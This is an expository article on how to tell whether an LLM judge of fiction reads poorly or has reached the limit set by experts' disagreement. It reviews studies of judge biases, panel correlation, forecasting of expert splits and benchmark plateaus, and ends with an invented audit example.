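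Researchers can make the tests harder by reducing the damage in steps. They might add ten clichés to a story, then fewer, down to one, or spoil the metre of a whole poem, then one stanza, then one line. At each step, new editors and the judge choose between the original and the damaged version. If 92% of the editors still choose the original when the damaged version has only one added cliché, and the judge does so 60% of the time, the judge has discernment failure on the kind of small difference that matters in the top range.

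Pairs of different excellent stories whose order editors agree on are even closer to the judge's real task, because one story may be better for its ending or voice rather than because the other contains a planted fault. These pairs are harder to find, since researchers have to collect ten or more votes on each of many pairs, keep the few on which nearly everyone agrees, and confirm those with new editors. If a judge matches the editors on these pairs, and on damage so slight that the editors begin to disagree, poor reading probably isn't why it stalls.

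## Testing the judge where experts are split

A judge that can spot nonsense and damaged prose may still behave badly when experts split over two good texts. Accuracy won't reveal this, because the judge disagrees with about half the experts whichever text it picks. A perfect judge, a coin flip and a judge that always picks the first text would all score close to 50%. Researchers therefore have to look for patterns in the judge's choices over many pairs. An odd pattern isn't necessarily a fault, because people have habits too, and some of them are legitimate tastes.

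### The same kind of story 59 times out of 60

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by reasoning models, which work through a task at length before answering, with stories by models that answer directly. For each of 20 premises, stories by GPT-5 at two levels of effort were paired with stories by the older GPT-4o, and a story by DeepSeek-R1 was paired with one by DeepSeek-V3. This gave 60 pairs of stories, each 400 to 600 words long. Seven undergraduates in English and psychology read every pair without knowing which model wrote which story. They chose the better story on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity, and then the one they preferred overall.

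The readers barely agreed. On average, any two of them chose the same story 53.8% of the time, and alpha was 0.070. An earlier study that used the same five qualities reported an alpha of about 0.72, but its stories varied much more in quality. The narrower range of quality here could by itself explain the lower alpha.

The judge combined several versions of Llama and Qwen models. For each quality, the researchers used the version that best matched the human ratings from the earlier study. The combined judge's scores had a correlation of 0.646 with those ratings, which is somewhat inflated because the researchers had used the same ratings to choose the versions. In 59 of the 60 pairs of new stories, the judge gave the reasoning model's story a higher average score.

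The readers gave the reasoning models 232 of their 420 overall votes, or 55.2%. A judge that chose the reasoning model every time would therefore match 55.2% of the votes. This judge made one exception, so it matched between 53.6% and 56.9%, depending on how the readers voted on that pair. Two readers agreed on overall preference 51.9% of the time, which puts the attainable maximum between 52% and 60%. Judged by accuracy, it could be about as good as a judge can get. (The comparison is rough, because the judge averaged five scores while the readers stated an overall preference.)

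The judge's failure shows in how uniformly it chooses, though uniform choices are not always a mistake. Readers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o by about 61% to 39%. If that small majority held for every pair, the most accurate judge would choose GPT-5 all 40 times, as this one did. The DeepSeek pairs are better evidence. Readers gave R1 only 43% of their votes, but the judge chose it in 19 of 20 pairs. A judge with no preference between the two models would choose R1 at least that often about once in 50,000 times. The readers' lean towards V3 may be chance, since the 95% interval just includes an even split, but they showed no sign of favouring R1 overall.

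The judge also treated the five qualities too much alike. Against V3's stories, R1's won 39% of readers' votes for engagement but 61% for emotional effect. The judge favoured the reasoning models on every quality, most strongly on engagement, where they won 96% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win.

Readers can divide over a pair of stories as a whole and still agree about one quality, which gives researchers something to check the judge against. One pair had the premise "Hide something from your reader until the very end." The narrator of GPT-5's story turns out to be the house that a woman is leaving, while GPT-4o's story follows a girl mourning her brother. Readers preferred GPT-4o's story by five votes to two, but all seven chose it for empathy. The judge scored GPT-5's story slightly higher for empathy, 5.0 to 4.9. New readers should confirm such cases, because some unanimous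 votes could be due to chance. Seven readers choosing at random would all agree once in 64 times, or about five times in the study's 300 comparisons of single qualities.

The study suggests that the judge was reacting to style. It tended to give higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences (a correlation of −0.70 with average sentence length). But readers also tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences (−0.59). Part of that second correlation is probably luck, because votes this noisy should correlate at less than 0.5 even with a perfect predictor. Still, preferring short sentences could be a legitimate taste that the judge shares with readers. Sentence length also can't easily explain the DeepSeek result, since R1's and V3's sentences were about equally long.

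Researchers could test the explanation by splitting the long sentences in GPT-4o's stories and joining the short ones in GPT-5's, while changing as little else as possible. If the judge's choices then reverse but the readers' don't, sentence length influences the judge much more than it influences the readers.

At least one reader had a taste close to the judge's. Reader 7 preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and Reader 1 in only 37%, and the judge would agree with each of them about that often. Either preference is fine in a reader, but the researchers wanted a judge that could stand in for readers in general.

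The study is small, and its researchers call it exploratory. The readers were students at one university, not professional editors. They had to choose even when they saw no difference, which can make indifference look like a preference. The researchers used only 20 premises and kept one story per model for each. The study shows that a judge can fail in this way without losing accuracy, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

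### A perfect score for every story

A judge's inability to tell texts apart can go unnoticed when it scores them one at a time, because it can give them all top marks. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) used 100 stories by Reddit users and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, without knowing who had written them. They gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the models' stories 3.27, but the difference was not significant. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gave every model-written story 5 for creativity and for five other qualities, including originality and literary value.

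The judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 for creativity, so the gap between the two groups was about a tenth of a point for both the judge and the people. These averages show no special bias towards model-written stories. However, the judge gave the models' stories identical creativity scores, so it can't rank them. Bias is clearer for novelty, where the judge favoured the models' stories by 0.70 points and people favoured them by 0.15.

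A preference for model-written prose could be a legitimate taste, and the lay readers in Ismayilzada's study shared it. People can also be generous markers. But it is hard to imagine a reader with any taste in fiction finding all 100 stories by five writers perfectly original.

The judge may be able to distinguish between stories that a five-point scale makes it score the same. To find out, researchers could have it choose between pairs of stories it scored 5, showing each pair in both orders. If it consistently picks the same story in both orders, the scale was too coarse. If its choices change with the order, it probably can't distinguish between the stories.

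The human ratings give only a rough comparison. Tutone and colleagues had about 2.2 ratings per story, mostly from native Italian speakers, who could read the stories in Italian translation. The human and model stories also came from different prompts, so one group may have had better premises.

### One label for nearly everything

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, found the opposite pattern. They labelled 150 plots by people creative and 150 by language models uncreative, because earlier research had found models' plots less varied and worse paced. They counted the judge as calling a plot creative if it gave the plot at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only 3 of the human plots and none of the models' plots got those scores, so the judge matched these labels 51% of the time, about the same as chance.

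But the judge could tell the groups apart better than that. Its average score was 2.69 for the human plots and 2.02 for the model plots. Given the spread of the scores, and assuming they were normally distributed, a random human plot would outscore a random model plot about 76% of the time. When human annotators compared random pairs from the study's three datasets, which also covered problem-solving and research ideas, they matched the labels 73% of the time. So the judge may have separated the two groups about as well as people do, and much of its apparent failure came from the cutoff.

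A judge may give nearly every text the same label because it is strict, like a magazine editor who rejects 99 stories out of 100. Before concluding that the judge can't tell better writing from worse, researchers should move the cutoff or ask it to choose between texts.

Researchers can also reverse the question. For the problem-solving tasks, Lu and colleagues asked the judge whether a solution was conventional, then whether it was unconventional. About 20% of the evaluations contradicted each other. The judge's taste in solutions can't explain this, because both questions call for the same judgment. Wording can affect people's answers too, so researchers should give a human panel both versions before deciding how unusual the judge is.

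### Changing the author's name

When two texts are closely matched, even a small hint about who wrote one may decide the verdict. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. The researchers took 30 of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write a version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which version better captured the style. Some saw the texts without authorship labels, some with the correct labels, and some with the labels swapped.

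| Share choosing GPT-4's version | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The labels biased both people and models, but their effect on the models was about two and a half times as large. Swapping them moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3.

The models' reasons also changed with the labels. In the Cockney exercise, the translator of Queneau's book respelled many words to imitate the accent, while GPT-4 mostly used slang. With the correct labels, the models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 trials, and some praised the human version's spelling as a serious attempt at the accent. With the labels swapped, they chose GPT-4's version in 35 of 39 trials, and some called the same spelling exaggerated or unreadable. Someone who read only one set of explanations would think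 the models had a settled view about how to write dialect.

Knowing the author can be a legitimate reason to value a text differently, as when a reader cares whether the writer of a poem about grief has ever grieved. But the author's name can't change whether a text follows a rule. One of Queneau's exercises bans the letter "e". The human translation has none, while GPT-4's version has nine. With the labels swapped, the models chose GPT-4's version in 23 of 36 trials, up from 11 of 38. People chose it less often after the swap, 6 times out of 33 compared with 12 out of 31. The samples are small, but the models appear to have penalized a plain error less when the text was labeled as a person's work.

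Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026), in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, found a similar bias in ratings of single stories. They had ChatGPT write three Italian stories in the manner of Roald Dahl, then told four models that the author was a person, an AI, or both working together. Asked whether a story could win a literary prize, the models gave an average of 3.09 out of 5 when told that a person had written it and 2.35 when told that an AI had. This gap may be reasonable, since a prize jury might well reject a machine-written story. It is harder to justify the models' higher ratings for the beauty of the same stories under a human name (5.34 out of 7, compared with 4.92). The four models were small or old by 2026, and the study had no human raters for comparison.

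These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Tutone and colleagues, whose judge favoured model-written stories but saw no authors' names. A judge can favour model-written prose and still mark down any text that carries an AI label. If researchers test it only with the labels showing, the two tendencies may partly cancel out and make it look fair. They should therefore test it without names first, then add true and false names to the same texts.

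### Changing the order or the length

Judges often favour whichever text they see first. This can't be a matter of taste, because the order is not part of either text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested for this bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showing judges the two similar answers in both orders. Most of the judges favoured the first position. The size of the effect depends on the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini but only 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini, and the second result could easily be chance.

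According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, order matters most when the two answers are close in quality. The Bradley–Terry formula shows why. Suppose the story shown first gets a bonus of 0.5 points. If one story leads by 3 points before the bonus, the judge chooses it 97% of the time when it comes first and 92% when it comes second. If it leads by only 0.2, the judge chooses it 67% of the time when it comes first and 43% when it comes second, so the order decides which story usually wins. A judge could therefore seem consistent on pairs with an obvious winner and still depend heavily on order in the top range.

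Order affects people's choices too, and *JudgeLM* (2023) cites research on this from 1984 and 2006. An editor or a judge with no preference between two stories still has to choose one, and picking the first does little harm if the researchers randomize the order. It does harm when researchers treat that choice as an opinion about the writing. To avoid this, they can show the judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if it chooses a different story the second time. They should do the same with the editors, or at least show each order to half of them.

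Length is more complicated, because a reader may reasonably enjoy a fuller story. Judges can favour long answers even when shorter ones are clearer or more accurate, a tendency that *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* calls verbosity bias. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that judges' verdicts became less stable when an answer grew longer without getting better. To test for this in fiction, a writer could add a paragraph that repeats what the story already says. If the judge prefers the longer version and editors don't, it is rewarding padding. A scene that adds something new would be a poor test, since some editors might prefer the story with it.

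Judges may also favour text from their own model family, which researchers call self-preference. A judge that often picks its own family's texts may simply be picking the better ones, so *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often each judge preferred its own family's feedback on stories with how often judges from other families preferred that same feedback. The Gemma judge preferred its own family's feedback 3.8 percentage points more often than the other families' judges did, and the Llama judge 2.6 points more often, while the Qwen judge preferred its own 2.8 points less often. These effects are small compared with the effect of authors' names.

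The comparison can't detect a preference that all the judges share, such as a liking for model-written prose in general. Tutone and colleagues call their Llama judge's bias self-preference, but none of the five models that wrote their stories was a Llama model.

### Why agreement among judges is little comfort

In the study of reasoning models, all five versions of the judge favoured those models' stories, in 77.5% to 96.3% of comparisons. Their agreement is limited evidence that they were right, because three of the five used the same Llama model, and judges that share training data or habits can make the same mistakes. When experts are split on a pair, a developer should worry more if the judges are unanimous than if they are divided. If 24 editors divide evenly and nine judges all pick the ornate story, the judges probably share a preference that the editors don't.

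Researchers can estimate how much independent evidence a panel of *n* judges provides from the average correlation between their errors, ρ:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between nine judges on a task unrelated to literary merit. The formula gives 9 / 4.13, or 2.18 effective judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

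Using different models as judges helps less than one might hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the prompt didn't eliminate their shared errors. However, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research in which a panel of small judges from different families matched human ratings more closely than one large judge. Both findings can be true because averaging cancels only the errors that judges don't share.

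Human experts can also share a bias, but researchers can recruit editors with different training. Finding model judges with different training is harder because many models learn from similar text.

### What a sound judge would report

A judge that must name a winner can't express that experts are divided. If it also reports its confidence, it should be less confident on pairs that split experts, but it may not be. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) had people and a judge decide which of two stories was more similar to a third and rate their confidence. The judge gave its highest confidence rating most of the time. In those cases, it agreed with people at least 94% of the time when they were confident too, but only about two thirds of the time when they were very unsure. The task measured similarity, not quality, but the same overconfidence would be a serious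 fault in a judge of excellent fiction. Human readers can be overconfident too. The seven students were confident in their ratings, even though they barely agreed.

A sound judge would instead forecast how the experts will divide. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* recommends modelling the whole distribution of readers' preferences, because when readers hardly agree, the majority depends on which readers took part. Researchers can grade these forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. They count each expert's vote as 1 for the first story or 0 for the second, subtract the predicted share of votes for the first story, square the result, and average over the experts.

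| Forecast share for the first story | Experts divide 50–50 | Experts divide 95–5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.05 |

If both judges had to pick a winner on the evenly split pair, each would match half the experts. The Brier score distinguishes them because it penalizes the judge that was nearly certain. Always forecasting 50% is not a good strategy either, because the score heavily penalizes it on pairs where the experts agree.

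A useful report would also explain why the experts are split. *JudgeProfile* (2026) describes a case in which seven people compared two answers. All seven found the first more cautious and the second more direct, but they split 2–5 over which was better. The 21 language models in the study split 8–13, so models don't always agree with each other either. For the two stories about the widow's workshop, a judge might report that the spare one is tighter, the ornate one has richer imagery, and about half the editors will prefer each.

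The hardest part is predicting which editors will prefer which story. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tries to simulate individual evaluators from examples of their judgments. The seven students' choices show why this might work. Without reading the stories, someone who knew that Reader 7 usually preferred the reasoning models and Reader 1 usually didn't could have matched Reader 7 on 80% of pairs and Reader 1 on 63%. A good judge should do better by learning what each reader values. For example, Readers 1 and 3 seemed to value engagement and authenticity more than the other qualities, although seven readers are too few to establish general types.

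To test this, researchers would show the judge some of each editor's choices and have it predict her choices on new pairs. The judge can't be right every time, because editors are inconsistent. If an editor repeats her own choice on 75% of pairs, the best possible score for predicting her is between 75% and 85%, by the same reasoning that gives the maximum for a whole panel.

This test also separates a judge that can account for why editors disagree from one that detects no difference between the stories. Both would predict an even split over the widow stories. But if the first judge also predicts 20 of the 24 individual votes correctly, the second would have only about a 1 in 1,300 chance of doing as well by guessing.

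## Finding out whether a better judge closes the gap

When a judge stalls, researchers can test another one on the same texts and labels. If the second judge scores higher by more than chance would explain, the first stalled because of its own limits rather than the experts' disagreement. This works even if nobody has calculated the highest attainable score, because any score a judge has reached must be attainable.

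The labels record particular people's preferences, so a judge can score higher by learning those people's habits or by finding a shortcut that happens to predict their choices, such as telling human writing from machine writing. A higher score is good evidence of better reading only if the judge also scores higher on other people's labels and on texts where the shortcut doesn't work.

### Predicting Reddit votes

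*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) has 2,480 test pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a shared prompt and readers vote on them. Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, and the one with more votes is labelled the winner. Every story has at least ten votes, and the vote counts in each pair clearly differ. The winner was always posted later, so it can't have won by being online longer.

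The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the more popular story 73% of the time. A prompted Llama model with 8 billion parameters did so 58% of the time, but a Llama model of the same size, trained as a reward model on 43,827 other pairs of stories, reached 78%. So neither prompted judge reached the highest accuracy possible on these labels, and the small one was far below it.

Some of what the trained judge learned is probably one forum's taste. The researchers found that stories with introspection or jokes about storytelling tended to win, while those with sustained first-person narration tended to lose. A simple model that used only features like these picked the winner in 61% of pairs. Votes also depend on things outside the text, such as the author's reputation.

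Before the researchers balanced the training pairs for length, the longer story won 65% of them. A judge trained on those pairs learned to strongly prefer longer stories.

To test whether the trained judge's preferences carried over to new stories, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The judge picked the best and worst story in each set, and 46 crowd workers who compared the two preferred the judge's best only 56.4% of the time. That is a weak result for a choice between the best and worst of 64, though the stories may have been very similar, or the crowd workers may have disagreed with one another.

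A larger model has added little so far. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on LitBench data, and it matched the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. The test pairs and training procedure differed from those of Fein and colleagues, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. If judges do level off at just under 80%, either the votes are too noisy to predict any better or the training method has reached its limit. Vote totals aren't enough to tell which, because they don't measure how often two individual readers would choose the same story.

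The effect of reasoning depended on how the judge learned to reason. Fein and colleagues trained one judge to write an explanation before its verdict, using GPT-4.1's explanations as examples, and its accuracy fell to 72%. GPT-4.1 itself was only 70% accurate as a judge, so the trained judge may have picked up mistakes from its explanations.

Raychev and colleagues instead rewarded a 4-billion-parameter judge whenever its reasoning led to the same verdict the 32-billion-parameter judge had given. The small judge's score rose from 60.0% to 83.2%, while copying a larger model's reasoning raised it to only 64.7%. Because the reference verdicts came from a model and not from people, the 83.2% measures how well a small model can imitate a larger one.

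### Learning from professional edits

Labels from professional writers are closer to what a judge of excellent fiction needs. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained judges on 1,000 paragraphs by language models, each paired with an expert writer's edited version. They labeled the pairs on the assumption that the edit improved the paragraph. They then tested the judges on 4,729 pairs from five datasets, four labeled by experts and one, LM Arena, by a crowd.

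The best of these judges averaged 74.3% across the five sets, compared with 64.3% for the best prompted model, o3. The table shows the percentage correct on each set. The last column shows the scores Fein and colleagues report for their own trained judge.

| Dataset | What it compares | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with five examples | o3 | AI detector | Judge trained on edits | Judge trained on Reddit votes |
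|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and machine writing | 7.5 | 39.5 | 67.7 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 50.2 |
| Art or Artifice | Stories by people and models | 56.2 | 68.8 | 85.4 | 72.6 | 80.6 | 47.2 |
| LAMP | Machine drafts and edited versions | 37.8 | 40.3 | 41.4 | 56.5 | 72.6 | 47.8 |
| Style Mimic | Two pieces of human writing | 47.7 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.3 | 67.3 | 66.8 |
| LM Arena | Two machine texts, crowd labels | 55.4 | 55.5 | 59.6 | 48.4 | 51.0 | 53.8 |

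Pangram, the AI detector, is a commercial product that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. It wasn't built to assess quality, yet its average of 65.0% is higher than any prompted model's. It gets that score mainly from Synthetic Mirror, where the human text is always the right answer. The judge trained on edits also got nearly all of those pairs right, and may also have done so by recognizing machine text. Without that set, the trained judge's average falls to 68% and o3's to 63%, so the trained judge's lead shrinks from ten points to about four.

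Its result on LAMP is better evidence that training can improve a judge's reading. The prompted models scored about 40%, so they usually preferred the version the experts had rejected. The trained judge scored 72.6%. Detecting machine writing can explain only part of that, since the detector scored 56.5%. The test paragraphs came from the same collection as the training data, so the judge may have learned the faults that these particular editors like to remove. Even so, the prompted models were missing something the experts could see.

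Style Mimic is the closest of the five to the top range. It uses excerpts by award-winning authors and imitations of them by MFA students. Adding five examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score there from 47.7% to 67.3%, so much of its failure came from the original prompt. The same examples barely helped on LAMP, and adding more didn't improve the overall score.

Four very different judges scored about 67% on Style Mimic: a prompted reasoning model, GPT-4o with examples, a judge trained on edits, and a judge trained on Reddit votes. Another reasoning model, o1, scored 68.7%. With only 300 pairs, each score could be off by about five points, but their similarity suggests that either 67% is close to the highest attainable score or all the judges miss the same things.

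Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by having two experts choose independently from each pair. If the experts agreed on clearly more than 67% of pairs, the attainable maximum would also be above 67%, and all the judges would be falling short of it. Researchers could also check whether the judges are right on the same pairs. If they are right on different pairs, combining their verdicts should beat 67%, and the plateau would be a coincidence.

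Chakrabarty and colleagues also checked their judge against nine professional writers, who ranked language-model drafts alongside edited versions of them. When two versions differed by more than 3 points on the judge's ten-point scale, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring one 80% of the time, which is evidence that the judge is right about large gaps. When they differed by half a point or less, the figure was 55%. That could mean either that the judge fails on close pairs or that the writers are divided over them.

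The researchers later retrained the judge to recognize better writing. They added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, each scored 7.5. Nobody rated the individual paragraphs, so these scores reflect the writers' standing. The retrained judge gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and language models between 4.8 and 6.6. It could have produced much of that gap just by recognizing human prose.

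But the judge responded to more than authorship. When the models received detailed content to work from, the newer ones' median scores rose to about 7, even though their paragraphs were still machine-written.

### One reasoning judge far ahead of the others

If every text in a test comes from a machine, a judge can't succeed by spotting human authors. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test, WritingPreferenceBench. Twenty language models wrote the texts, which ranged from poems and stories to product reviews. Eleven annotators from a professional annotation service, four for English and seven for Chinese, trained for eight hours and then scored the texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The final set has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

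Fourteen prompted judges averaged 53.9%, and four reward models that score without reasoning averaged 52.7%. The paper contrasts these with 81.8% for reward models that reason before scoring, and concludes that judging creative writing may require reasoning.

The 81.8% comes from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs alone, and the same model scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs. The two other reasoning reward models scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, below the best prompted judge's 68.7%. Among the prompted judges, those that reasoned did no better than the rest, and one of them, o3, scored only 48.1%. So reasoning alone doesn't explain the 81.8%, which is probably due to something particular to that model.

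One model's higher score is enough to prove that the other judges could have done better, provided that model was judging quality. It may instead have favored longer texts. The paper describes the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so a few very long texts account for much of that gap. Researchers could test whether the model relied on length by scoring it only on pairs in which the shorter text was preferred. The results table also needs checking, because two reward models have identical English scores in every genre, which looks like a copying error.

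The annotation rules may make the labels look more settled than they are. At least two of three annotators had to prefer the same text in a pair, but that always happens if nobody gives a tie. The requirement that the scores differ by at least a point is stricter, but it also moves the test away from the top range. The preferred English texts averaged 2.9, close to the grade for publishable work, while the rejected ones averaged 1.6, between "formulaic" and "competent".

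### Finding individual phrases that work or don't

A judge's choice of the better text doesn't show what the judge noticed. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected more detailed judgments. They hired 26 professional writers to read passages of about 400 words, half from *New Yorker* fiction and half generated by language models. The writers said whether selected expressions made sense by themselves, fitted their context, and were novel. One writer praised "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers". An expression from GPT-5, in which someone said blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", didn't fit its context.

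The researchers then asked language models to find the expressions that at least one writer had marked. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of its picks that are correct with the share of the marked expressions it finds. If the writers marked ten expressions and a model picked ten, four of them correctly, its F1 would be 40.

On novel expressions, GPT-5 with examples scored about 41, compared with 9.6 for random guessing. On expressions that didn't fit, it scored 13.5, compared with 2.3 for random guessing, and no model reached 20. Five leading models from 2025 scored about the same, and adding examples to the prompt made little difference. Models fine-tuned on 60% of the data all did worse than the large reasoning models, but that training set was small, drawn from about 110 passages.

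The writers may not have agreed on the faults, so models may not be especially poor at finding them. Saakyan and colleagues report kappas of 0.78 for novelty and 0.72 for fit, using a version of kappa that assumes two people would agree half the time by chance. Those values mean that two writers gave the same answer for about 89% of expressions on novelty and 86% on fit.

The writers applied the two labels to only 7% and 8% of expressions. Two people marking expressions at random at those rates would agree on 87% and 85% of them, mostly ones that neither had marked. The writers agreed on which expressions didn't fit hardly more than chance would predict.

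An F1 of 13.5 may therefore result from poor reading by the models, or it may be close to the best anyone could do against such scattered marks. To find out, researchers could score each writer against the other two in the same way. If the writers scored 40 on the faults, the models' low score would be due to discernment failure, but if the writers scored 15, a better model could hardly raise the score.

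Saakyan and colleagues also counted the expressions GPT-5 labelled novel and those it labelled ill-fitting in pairs of passages that other people had compared. Expert writers tended to prefer the passage with more novel expressions, but the number of ill-fitting ones made no difference to them. Crowd voters tended to reject passages with more ill-fitting expressions, and novelty had a weaker effect. The comparison is loose because the experts and the crowd read different texts, but it suggests that GPT-5's judgments of what doesn't fit are closer to the crowd's than to the experts'. A developer who validated GPT-5 only on crowd votes wouldn't discover this.

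### Concepts that level off as models grow

None of these studies follows a judge's ability across many sizes of model and many literary qualities. Spangher and colleagues come closest in their work on articulation, though they tested whether one model can convey a concept to another, without asking either to rank texts. Their method has five steps:

1. Write an instruction for a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and search for the wording that works best.
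2. Have one model follow the instruction and label a set of texts yes or no.
3. Show a second model 30 of the labelled texts, without the instruction, and have it write a rule that would produce those labels.
4. Have the first model apply both the original instruction and the reconstructed rule to new texts, and measure how well the two sets of labels match.
5. Repeat this for pairs drawn from 14 models with between 1.2 and 73 billion parameters, and see how the match changes as the models become more capable.

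The fourth step measures mutual information, which is how much you can learn about one set of labels from the other. Suppose half the texts are labelled yes. If the two sets are unrelated, their mutual information is 0 bits. If they match on 75% of texts, with errors equally common in both directions, it is 0.19 bits. It rises to 0.53 bits at 90% and 1 bit for a perfect match. For comparison, the researchers included simple rules that a computer can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. A concept counts as conveyed if its mutual information is about as high as that of these rules between the best models.

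Of the 1,270 concepts, 321 had already reached that level and 884 were still improving with the most capable models. The other 65 appeared to level off below it. Many of these depend on knowledge of a social group or an audience, such as a community's in-jokes. More labelled texts didn't help, and all 65 stayed below that level even with GPT-5.6, a 2026 model far more capable than the other 14.

The models' failure would be unsurprising if people couldn't apply these concepts consistently, so Spangher and colleagues looked for studies of how well people agree on them. They found studies for 37 of the 65 concepts and report moderate or high agreement on 28, which is where their 76% comes from. For example, trained annotators agreed on whether television scenes were parody, with an alpha of 0.82. If people apply a concept consistently, it must have a shared meaning that they can use. The limit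 would then lie in the models, or in what the models can explain to each other in words.

This argument has a weakness, because the people and the models did different tasks. The annotators usually received a definition and applied it, but the second model had to work out the rule from 30 labelled examples, and people might fail at that too. A fair comparison would give people the same examples and ask them to work out the rule and apply it to new texts.

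The figures for human agreement also match the concepts only loosely, because they come from other studies that used different texts and definitions. A language model helped find these studies and choose the closest match for each concept. The search found no study for 28 of the 65 concepts. If people disagreed on all 28, the share of concepts with at least moderate agreement would fall from 76% to 43%. The sorting of concepts into categories is also uncertain, since 163 of the 1,270 concepts have less than a 60% chance of staying in the same category if the researchers resample their data.

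Models can also agree on a standard that people don't share. Human studies exist for 679 of the concepts that models could convey or were on course to convey, and people agreed poorly on 53% of those 679. For instance, two people rating how funny a joke is agree very little (an alpha of 0.12). A rule that one model can easily convey to another may therefore have little to do with what readers perceive.

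The results for fiction are more hopeful than the 76% suggests. Few of the concepts that levelled off came from creative writing, and results for qualities of whole stories, such as a coherent invented world, were mostly still improving. Judges may therefore get better at recognizing these qualities as models grow, though that is easier than ranking two excellent stories.

### When a better judge doesn't help

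If a stronger judge fails to improve on a weaker one, the weaker judge may already capture everything the experts agree on. But both judges may also miss the same things, which could explain the similar scores on Style Mimic. The labels may be too noisy, or the training set too small, as it may have been for Saakyan and colleagues. A model that is stronger in general also isn't necessarily a better judge. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested two families of models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. When asked which of two stories was more creative, every version with this training failed a basic competence check that both versions without it passed.

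Comparing the plateau with the attainable maximum removes some of this uncertainty. If several successive judges all stop clearly below that maximum, they are all missing something, even if they differ from one another. If they all stop just short of it, a better judge could improve on them by almost nothing.

A judge that does improve needs a second test too. The judge trained on Reddit votes gained 20 points on Reddit votes but scored about 50% on three of the four sets with expert labels. The judge trained on edits scored 51.0% on the crowd's choices. Both had learned something real about their own labellers without becoming better judges for everyone. A developer who wants a judge of excellent fiction should test any improvement on new pairs labelled by working writers and editors, with all the texts written by people or all by machines.

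The results that would best answer the question for current models are missing. The prompted judges in the four studies of preferences and close reading date from 2025 or earlier. Raychev and colleagues tested trained judges of five sizes in 2026, but scored them against another model. *EnGRICH* (2026) tests judges trained with human critiques, but its writing tests use votes from Reddit and the LM Arena crowd. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. Ying and colleagues selected those pairs for agreement, so the pairs can't show how often experts disagree.

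A search found no study that runs several generations of judges, including the leading models of 2026, on the same pairs of excellent texts with ten or more expert votes per pair. Expert votes are expensive, while running new models on existing pairs is cheap. Researchers need to collect the votes only once and can reuse them to test each new judge, as long as they keep the texts and votes private.

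## Reaching a verdict from the combined results

In this invented audit, a developer's judge has stalled on excellent stories, and she wants to know whether the judge reads badly or has reached the limit set by the experts' disagreement. She has eight editors vote on 400 pairs of stories. In 200 pairs, one story is sound and the other has a flaw, such as a plot that contradicts itself. In the other 200, both stories are in the top range. The editors vote alone, without seeing authors' names, and the judge then chooses from the same pairs.

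| | Flawed pairs | Top-range pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two editors | 82% | 58% |
| Attainable maximum | 82–90% | 58–70% |
| Judge's agreement with an editor | 70% | 57% |
| 95% interval for the judge | 64–76% | 50–64% |

The editors' agreement determines the range for the attainable maximum. The judge's intervals use margins of 6 and 7 points, which are correct for 200 pairs with one vote each. Eight votes per pair narrow the intervals, but eight editors are a small sample of the profession, which widens them.

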